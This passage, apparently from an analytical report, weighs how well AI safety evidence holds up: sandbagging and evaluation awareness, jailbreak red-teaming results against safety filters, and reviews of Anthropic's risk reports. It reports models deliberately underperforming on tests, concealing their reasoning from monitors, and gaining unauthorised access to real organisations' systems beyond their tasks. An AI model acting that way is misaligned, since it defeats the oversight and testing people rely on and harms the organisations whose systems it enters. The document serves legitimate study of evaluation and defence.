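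Two successes out of two are weak evidence. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the method could still fail on up to 78% of such models, at 95% confidence. Both models were variants of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Taylor and colleagues warned that password-trained models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to pursue a goal. The red team had also trained the concealment in directly, which may have made it harder to spot than concealment that arises by accident.

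Training worked only when the demonstrations came from the same kind of task as the test. This is only an inconvenience for questions with known answers, but Barnett and Thiergart had pointed out that nobody can write correct demonstrations of something no human knows how to do, such as exploiting an undiscovered type of vulnerability. The method is therefore hardest to use when testing for the abilities that would be most alarming.

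Sandbagging makes tests less likely to detect a dangerous capability, and more testing may not fix this. If a test finds a dangerous capability 90% of the time when the model makes an honest effort, a clean result lowers a 10% prior to about 1.1%, as calculated earlier. If 30% of dangerous models would successfully hold back, the detection rate falls to 63%, and the same clean result leaves a probability of 3.9%. A second test that misses different capabilities lowers this only to 3.3%, and no number of such tests can bring it below 3.2%, because a model that holds back on one will hold back on the others. Holding back is a shared cause of failure, like the leaking pipe above both of an aircraft's controllers. Only a different kind of evidence, such as fine-tuning results, can lower the probability further.

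### Models that recognise tests

A model that holds back only during tests must be able to tell when it is being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being tested in 1–2% of cases, while an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning did so in 20.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

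Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. According to Forkast, Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Mythos model found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

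Anthropic now tries to measure a model's unspoken awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's behavior. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the finding that awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated whether this influence made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair because readers need both the direction and size of the effect to correct the test results, and the 43% figure does not provide them.

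Anthropic estimated how much awareness of being tested had affected its audits of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its researchers suppressed one of the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated the audits. According to the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model), as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, rising above the ordinary rate for Claude Opus 4.5 but staying below that for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The original audits had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, assuming that the suppression changed nothing else that mattered. Suppressing random representations had much smaller effects, which supports that assumption.

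OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. In the tests, the model came across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

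Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose or a false one changed their performance substantially, in opposite directions. This suggests that performance depends less on whether a model recognises a test than on what it guesses the testers want, and that a wrong guess can make a safe model look unsafe.

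A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding but may be consistent with it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that tempted the model to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that line, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result may still fit OpenAI's finding because the line hinted at the purpose of the test as well as revealing that there was one. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

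These experiments mostly concern how models choose to behave rather than what they can do, but they still matter for arguments that a model lacks a capability. A model that misunderstands the purpose of a capability test may fail a task it could have done, even without intending to hide anything. Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's score. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. An inflated score is the less dangerous error here because it would lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards.

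Testers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how easily models identify particular tests, including those that developers rely on in their system cards. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts from real conversations instead of artificial scenarios, which works for ordinary misbehaviour but not for a capability that real users rarely ask for. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI treats recognition of tests as a limitation of fixed test suites and combines these suites with monitoring and adversarial audits.

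The error has run in both directions, so no single correction will suit every model. There is also reason to expect tests to become worse at detecting dangerous capabilities as models improve. The models most likely to have such a capability are also the most likely to notice a test, so a clean result from a weak model is little help in judging how far to trust a clean result from a strong one.

### When a model passes the tests

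The more immediate threat to inability arguments has been that models pass the tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly this happened in biology. A benchmark called Lab-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview could correct 75% of the errors in the benchmark's laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts managed with internet access. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicted in the article that inability arguments would fail within a year.

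A model can score high on a proxy task without being dangerous, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than making a pathogen, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Once nearly every model scores high, the test can no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. For example, if 95% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones score high, a high score raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 10.5%. Developers then need harder tests, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with a realistic task, and these cost more and take longer.

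Anthropic reached this point for biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. It had designed these for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out this capability, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had it. In one of its trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with access to Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic judged this result uncomfortably close to its threshold.

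OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it rated the system's biological and chemical capability "High", which triggered extra safeguards. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, again because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

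These decisions answer part of the "cannot prove a negative" objection. Each company had a rule for what to do when the evidence was inconclusive, so it did not have to prove that its model was dangerous before acting or harmless before releasing it. The heart-rhythm guideline for medicines likewise calls for closer monitoring, not a ban, when a study cannot exclude an effect. But regulators wrote the rule for medicines, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

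A developer can also keep claiming that a model lacks a capability after its tests have stopped supporting the claim. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, meaning that it scored too high for the tests to rule anything out. The company still concluded that the model had not reached the next threshold, which concerned the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

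The survey provides some evidence, since people who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But nobody knows how likely it was to detect the dangerous capability if the model had it. The 16 employees worked for a company with an interest in the answer and probably had many of the same experiences with the model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 16 independent judgments would be. A regulator could reasonably ask how often similar groups had been right about earlier models.

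Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments strong for weak models but poor for advanced ones, because a model that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. As models advanced, they expected developers to turn to control arguments, which hold that safeguards will stop the model or its users from causing harm even though the model is capable of it.

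## Testing safeguards against attackers

Developers try to stop people from misusing a capable model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, adding filters that check both questions and answers, and closing the accounts of users who keep trying. A jailbreak is a prompt or method that gets past these defences. Attackers look for failures deliberately and reuse the ones they find, whereas aircraft engineers and drug regulators mostly study failures that nobody intends.

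### Why an attacker changes the statistics

Suppose a safeguard has a flaw that ordinary users trigger once in 10 million requests. Testers who sent a million ordinary requests would have about a 90% chance of missing it. In a billion ordinary requests, the flaw would produce about 100 harmful answers, mostly for people who had no use for them.

Suppose one person works out which wording triggers the flaw. For that person, the failure rate is 100%. If they post the wording online and 1,000 people use it for 50 requests each, the model gives 50,000 harmful answers, all to people who wanted them. The estimate of one in 10 million is still correct for ordinary users, but it describes the average case. Safety against an attacker depends on the worst case, meaning whether any input works and how much effort it takes to find one.

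Finding the flaw by luck would take about 10 million attempts. Attackers usually need far fewer, because they can see which attempts came close and build on them. The calculation engineers use for backup systems also doesn't hold against attackers. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests independently, a random harmful request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both. But an attacker who finds one that both filters miss can reuse it to get past them every time.

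### What the tests have found

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested two filters that Anthropic had built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One filter read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs correct help with most of them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares such a method to a recipe and contrasts it with a single lapse.

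Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The researchers traced one apparent success to a software error that had let the model keep writing briefly after the filter flagged its answer. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, which made it harder to attack but less useful.

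A later version of the two-filter design, tuned to refuse only about 0.1% of ordinary conversations, did worse. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attackers found four methods that worked on all eight questions in a new test, after an average of 27 hours each. Anthropic then tried a single filter that reads each answer together with the question, and later a cheaper version that works in two stages:

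| Safeguard | Attackers' queries | Methods that worked on at least six of eight questions | Methods that worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

Per query, attackers found about half as many serious flaws in the second system as in the first. But with so few flaws, two equally weak systems would produce a gap at least that favourable to the second about a quarter of the time. The zero for the two-stage filter is also less reassuring than it looks, because experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's final design, which added a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, withstood more than 1,700 hours of attack and flagged only 0.05%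 of real traffic.

Academic researchers have often tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Some defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page. Most of the original papers had reported that attackers almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences had stopped about 99% of the standard attacks in a benchmark but stopped fewer than 5% of the adapted ones.

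Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and they tested each defence by itself, so a company's layered safeguards might hold up better. Their results still show that the original tests had very little power to detect weaknesses, because a defence that stops every attack on a list may not stop a new one.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to break the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute expected novices to take far longer. But its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. More capable models were not reliably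 harder to break, and the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much work the developer put into them.

### One model, two verdicts

In mid-2026, two groups tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got opposite results. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which could be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tried 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by an expert. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the dangerous requests in one field, such as chemistry or hacking. None of the 1,500 was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

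In every round of testing, however, often within hours, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was told about before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The two groups simulated very different attackers. The institute's experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, which real attackers cannot see. FAR.AI's researchers left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because these are more complex and expensive. A determined attacker would probably know less than the institute's experts but adapt more than FAR.AI's test allowed.

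FAR.AI's clean result was also weak evidence about the attacks it did cover. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. With 100 million combinations, there could still be as many as 300,000. The automated grader also missed 23.6% of the successful attacks in a sample that people had checked. If it missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69% and not counted as universal. Timm and colleagues acknowledged that there might be more jailbreaks than they had counted, and described passing their test as a minimum standard.

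The test was better at comparing models. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58, but would need more than $14,000 for either of the two strongest models. An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so even an excellent safeguard protects the public only to the extent that competing models are also hard to break.

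### How a claim about expert hours expires

Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours of testing limits how often attackers are likely to find one. If they find them at a steady rate, the rule of three puts that rate, with 95% confidence, at most at about one per 1,600 hours. That is only a month's work for ten people working full-time. For many purposes, one success is enough, because attackers can share the method.

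The claim also applies only to the people who took part, the prizes they were offered, the ten questions they had to get answered and the version of the filters they attacked. Attackers found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's less strict version of the same design, spending an average of 27 hours on each, so the earlier result could not simply be applied to that version.

Attackers get better tools even if the safeguard stays the same. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. With the best one, an attacker could complete 10% of the hacking tasks in a benchmark. That method stopped working altogether after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. This is good evidence that the safeguards block that method, but much weaker evidence that they block attacks nobody has found yet. In its system card, OpenAI accepted that some universal jailbreaks probably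 exist for any model, and aimed to make them slow and expensive to find.

Developers can renew the claim by testing again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes new automated attacks and checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work. In OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, and filters may catch some of the requests they accept. The improvement on these attacks is large, but an attacker can try others that were not in the set.

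A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also repair flaws after attackers find them. Suppose attackers around the world spend a total of 1,000 hours a week on a model and find a universal jailbreak for every 1,600 hours of work, or about once every 11 days. If the developer notices and fixes each one within two days, attackers have a working jailbreak about 15% of the time. If each fix takes a month, that rises to about 73%. Evidence about how quickly a developer detects and repairs flaws can therefore matter as much as evidence about how long the safeguards withstood attack.

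### Attackers in nuclear and aviation security

The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it could not measure the risk, but it still requires plants to defend against sabotage. Federal regulations (10 CFR 73.1) describe the attackers a plant must be able to stop, which regulators call the design basis threat. The threat includes well-trained people willing to kill or die, possibly with an insider's help, as well as vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The details are secret. An operator must show that its guards and barriers would defeat such an attack, but does not have to estimate how often one will happen. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to test plants' security at least every three years, including with mock attacks.

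The rules also don't require operators to build special defences against an attack by an enemy of the United States, because the government is supposed to deal with that. The claim that a plant is secure therefore applies only to attackers no stronger than the one described in the rules.

Aviation regulators mostly treat security separately from the safety of an aircraft's design. In the United States, the FAA certifies the aircraft, while the Transportation Security Administration oversees passenger and luggage screening. Nobody has to show that hijackings happen less than once in a billion flight hours. But security rules can fail if they assume the wrong attacker. Before September 2001, airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, since most hijackers had wanted to negotiate. The hijackers on 11 September wanted to crash the aircraft. Airlines then installed reinforced cockpit doors,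 and in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain before flying into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

AI developers can also specify the kind of attacker a safeguard should stop. OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards partly to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking large numbers of poorly protected systems. Testers can check whether the safeguards do this by hiring people of similar skill, giving them a realistic budget and seeing if they succeed.

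Adversaries therefore make the safety of AI models partly a security problem, of a kind that governments already regulate. A failure rate like aviation's one in a billion is the wrong sort of evidence for such a problem. AI makes the problem harder in some respects. Few people can attempt to storm a nuclear plant, and those who fail rarely get to try again, whereas anyone with an account can attack a chatbot from home thousands of times and may lose only the account. But a company that hosts its model can record every attempt, which gives it a chance to learn from attacks before one succeeds.

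### Cryptography and the attack on HAWK

Like AI developers, cryptographers face attackers who can work cheaply and in private. They usually publish a scheme's design, assume that attackers know it, and estimate how much computation it would take to break. Other experts then spend years trying to find a faster attack. Nobody has proved that the most widely used ciphers are secure, so experts trust them largely because these attempts have failed.

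Cryptography's standard for security is much more demanding than the one for AI safeguards. Nasr and colleagues distinguished a cipher that current technology lacks the computing power to break from a defence that a cluster of graphics processors could beat in a day. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat may deter many people, but it would not count as secure in cryptography.

Even years of failed attacks can give false confidence. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, had survived two years and two rounds of expert review in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, had found a serious weakness in the scheme. Finding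 and checking the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had used before. For the smallest version of the scheme, it reduces the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removes much of its appeal. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition.

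Wetmore, who works for the security company Entrust, considered this an encouraging result because the review had found the flaw. That is a reasonable defence of the competition, since nobody had yet deployed HAWK. Human reviewers have also caught flaws late. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. But the two years of failed attacks on HAWK were evidence only about the reviewers and tools of that time. The Hacker News (2026) reported that five AI models, tested on a new benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks, broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes. A scheme that only a few people have studied now deserves less trust than its age would suggest.

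The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001, has a larger margin. The version that Mythos studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack weakened versions with fewer rounds to see how close they are to breaking the full cipher. Mythos sped up the best attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. That attack still requires the encryptions of about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which is impractical, and it does not work on all ten rounds. Cryptographers can therefore watch attacks improve and replace a cipher before they reach the full version. AI developers can track how many hours their safeguards last, but they have no comparable margin, because one new idea could reduce the time from weeks to minutes.

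The AES research also shows how a failed attack can mislead. At first Mythos did not seriously attempt the problem and reported that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, AES would have seemed stronger against AI than it was. Similarly, a model's safeguards can seem stronger than they are if the people a company hires to attack them give up early.

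### Released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer fix the safeguards on copies people have already made or take those copies back. The UK AI Security Institute says users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any filters released with it. In the earlier example, attackers had a working method 15% of the time if the developer fixed flaws within two days, but with released weights, the first working method they found would keep working.

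Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous things by leaving some material out of its training data. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked for open protein models and did little damage to their other abilities, but that the protection might not survive further training. An attacker who has the missing data could train the model on it. A developer that wants to release a model's weights therefore still needs an inability argument that holds after fine-tuning.

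Open models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a capability away from attackers. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even a safeguard that works perfectly on a closed model may therefore delay attackers by only about half a year. That could be long enough to patch much vulnerable software, but probably not to prepare a country for a new pathogen.

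## Developers' risk reports and the failures nobody listed

Tests of a model's abilities and tests of its safeguards each cover part of the danger, so a developer who claims that a model will not cause a catastrophe has to combine them in one argument. Anthropic has made the most complete attempts, in reports from October 2025, February 2026 and August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed at least part of each.

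In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for instance by secretly sabotaging safety research. They judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out a complex plan unnoticed. They called the document a risk report because they were only estimating the risk, and "safety case" might imply that they had shown it to be below a level fixed in advance. This is candid, but it leaves readers to decide whether the estimated risk is acceptable.

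The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic rated the risk as very low for sabotage, for automated research that speeds up technology dangerously, and for known types of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from new types of weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

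### The argument of August 2026

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a much more formal argument about misaligned models, those that do things a well-informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and on "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

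Anthropic listed eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could hold back its effort on safety research, or actively undermine it. It could plant flaws in computer code or in training data to help future misaligned models. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside the company. Or it could undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments. The total risk is then a sum:

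Total risk = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose

Anthropic split the first term according to whether the misalignment is already known and how widely it appears. For each kind, it multiplied the probability that the misalignment exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Its reasons for thinking the results small were roughly these:

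| Kind of misalignment | Why Anthropic expects little catastrophic harm |
|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but what people have seen is far from catastrophic, and monitoring would probably stop anything worse |
| Unknown, in many situations | Testing and everyday use would very probably have revealed it |
| Unknown, only in unusual situations | Models are not yet able to complete all the steps a catastrophe needs, and monitoring would probably catch them trying |

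Most of this depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the methods Anthropic uses to watch them. Anthropic was in effect claiming that its tests and monitoring are very likely to detect serious misbehaviour, so finding none is good evidence that there is none. It acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were wrong.

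The evidence for the claim comes from tests of how well models can reason without writing their reasoning down, omit things from what they write, disguise their actions, and choose when to misbehave. This argument relies on a model's inability to deceive, and a model that was good at deception might hide that ability too. The argument isn't completely circular, because testers can train a model to deceive and measure how good it becomes. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, objected that Anthropic had not used such training when testing how well the model could hide its reasoning.

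Anthropic also reasoned that a model would have to try many times before it did serious harm, and that one detection would be enough to raise the alarm. If monitoring catches each attempt with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts is about 96%. That chance falls to zero if the model misbehaves only where nobody is watching. A single success might be enough to do serious harm if the action is irreversible, such as the model copying itself to an outside computer.

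### Why the rating rose

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, tried to hide what they were doing.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic had assumed that a model would not misbehave on a large scale unless someone had trained it to, and that such misbehaviour would be easy to spot. The incident made Anthropic less confident of this, according to its August report.

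*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, so Anthropic discovered the fourth only while gathering transcripts for METR. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

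The wider scan found the four known incidents again, so they serve roughly the same purpose as the positive control in a heart-rhythm study. But finding four out of four shows, with 95% confidence, only that the scan catches at least 47% of such incidents. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the scan might do worse on other kinds of incidents.

A further case came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published its August report.

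Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. That was reasonable, because the incidents, though not catastrophic, showed that developers had misjudged how their models would behave and how quickly anyone would notice.

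In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic could never have justified rating the overall risk "very low", because it rated one part of that risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", and the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", but noted that nobody has strictly defined these words. An aircraft engineer who calls a failure "hazardous" commits the manufacturer to a limit of one such failure in 10 million flight hours. Anthropic's ratings have no such number attached, so new evidence can make a rating look doubtful but cannot clearly refute it.

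### METR's reviews

In its March 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it was much less satisfied with Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, an early version of the central claim of August. METR marked its view of this claim as "uncertain". The model might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR also found very limited evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence was its survey of 16 employees, and the company had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

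METR based some of its confidence on the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence about the model's abilities, because many people were trying to get as much out of it as they could, but it is weaker evidence about sabotage. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that four weeks have passed without an incident should expect only an even chance of four more. And a flaw that a model had planted in safety research to do damage later would cause no incident within weeks, so this record was unlikely to reveal the danger the report was about.

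In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey was again a weak point. METR expected Anthropic to revise the published version.

Anthropic's safety policy treats it as an early warning if AI progress reaches twice the pace it had before AI helped with the work. In its August report, the company told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

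METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. METR's own estimate for October, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because of AI.

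In a non-inferiority drug trial, neither a best estimate of 1.97 nor an interval that runs up to 3 would rule out a margin of 2. By that standard, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as possibly crossed, much as it did for biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since faster progress is part of the danger under review, but the removal prevents anyone else from checking the conclusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report.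 Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, can demand the evidence it wants and refuse the licence.

### Eleven months without filters

The most instructive failure in the August report involved a safeguard that everyone believed was on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, along with the record of anything the filters would have flagged. The filters were off there from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and held about 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had hired these contractors, often without checks that would have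 stopped a malicious applicant.

Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message these people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 30 still allows for about a tenth of the test transcripts to be worrying. The review would also have missed any misuse that Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag in the other 133 million exchanges. Even so, the review is fairly strong evidence that nobody used the gap on a large scale, and Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger.

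The gap weakened the February report more. Anthropic admitted that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk when it wrote that report, and it changed its earlier rating from "very low" to "low". It also thought the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

Thousands of hours of attacks on the filters could not have revealed this failure, because the testers were attacking filters that were running. An aircraft's backup controller can also fail unnoticed, so mechanics test it at regular intervals. Similarly, a developer could send a known forbidden question through every channel each day, which would limit an outage to a day at most. But this works only for the channels on the developer's list, and Anthropic had left this one off.

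Other hidden faults affected the evidence about deception. Developers read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, looking for signs of bad intentions. If that reasoning influences the model's rewards during training, the model may learn to write what the graders like to see. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning out of the reward process, but Mowshowitz quotes its admission that it failed to do so in 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. The company had earlier believed that it had removed almost all such errors, and then found more. It also discovered that filters meant to keep transcripts of a deceptive model out of its training data had been set up wrongly for several generations of models. Both errors weaken the claim that Anthropic would notice if a model were deceiving people, though neither shows that one is.

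### Pathways that are not on the list

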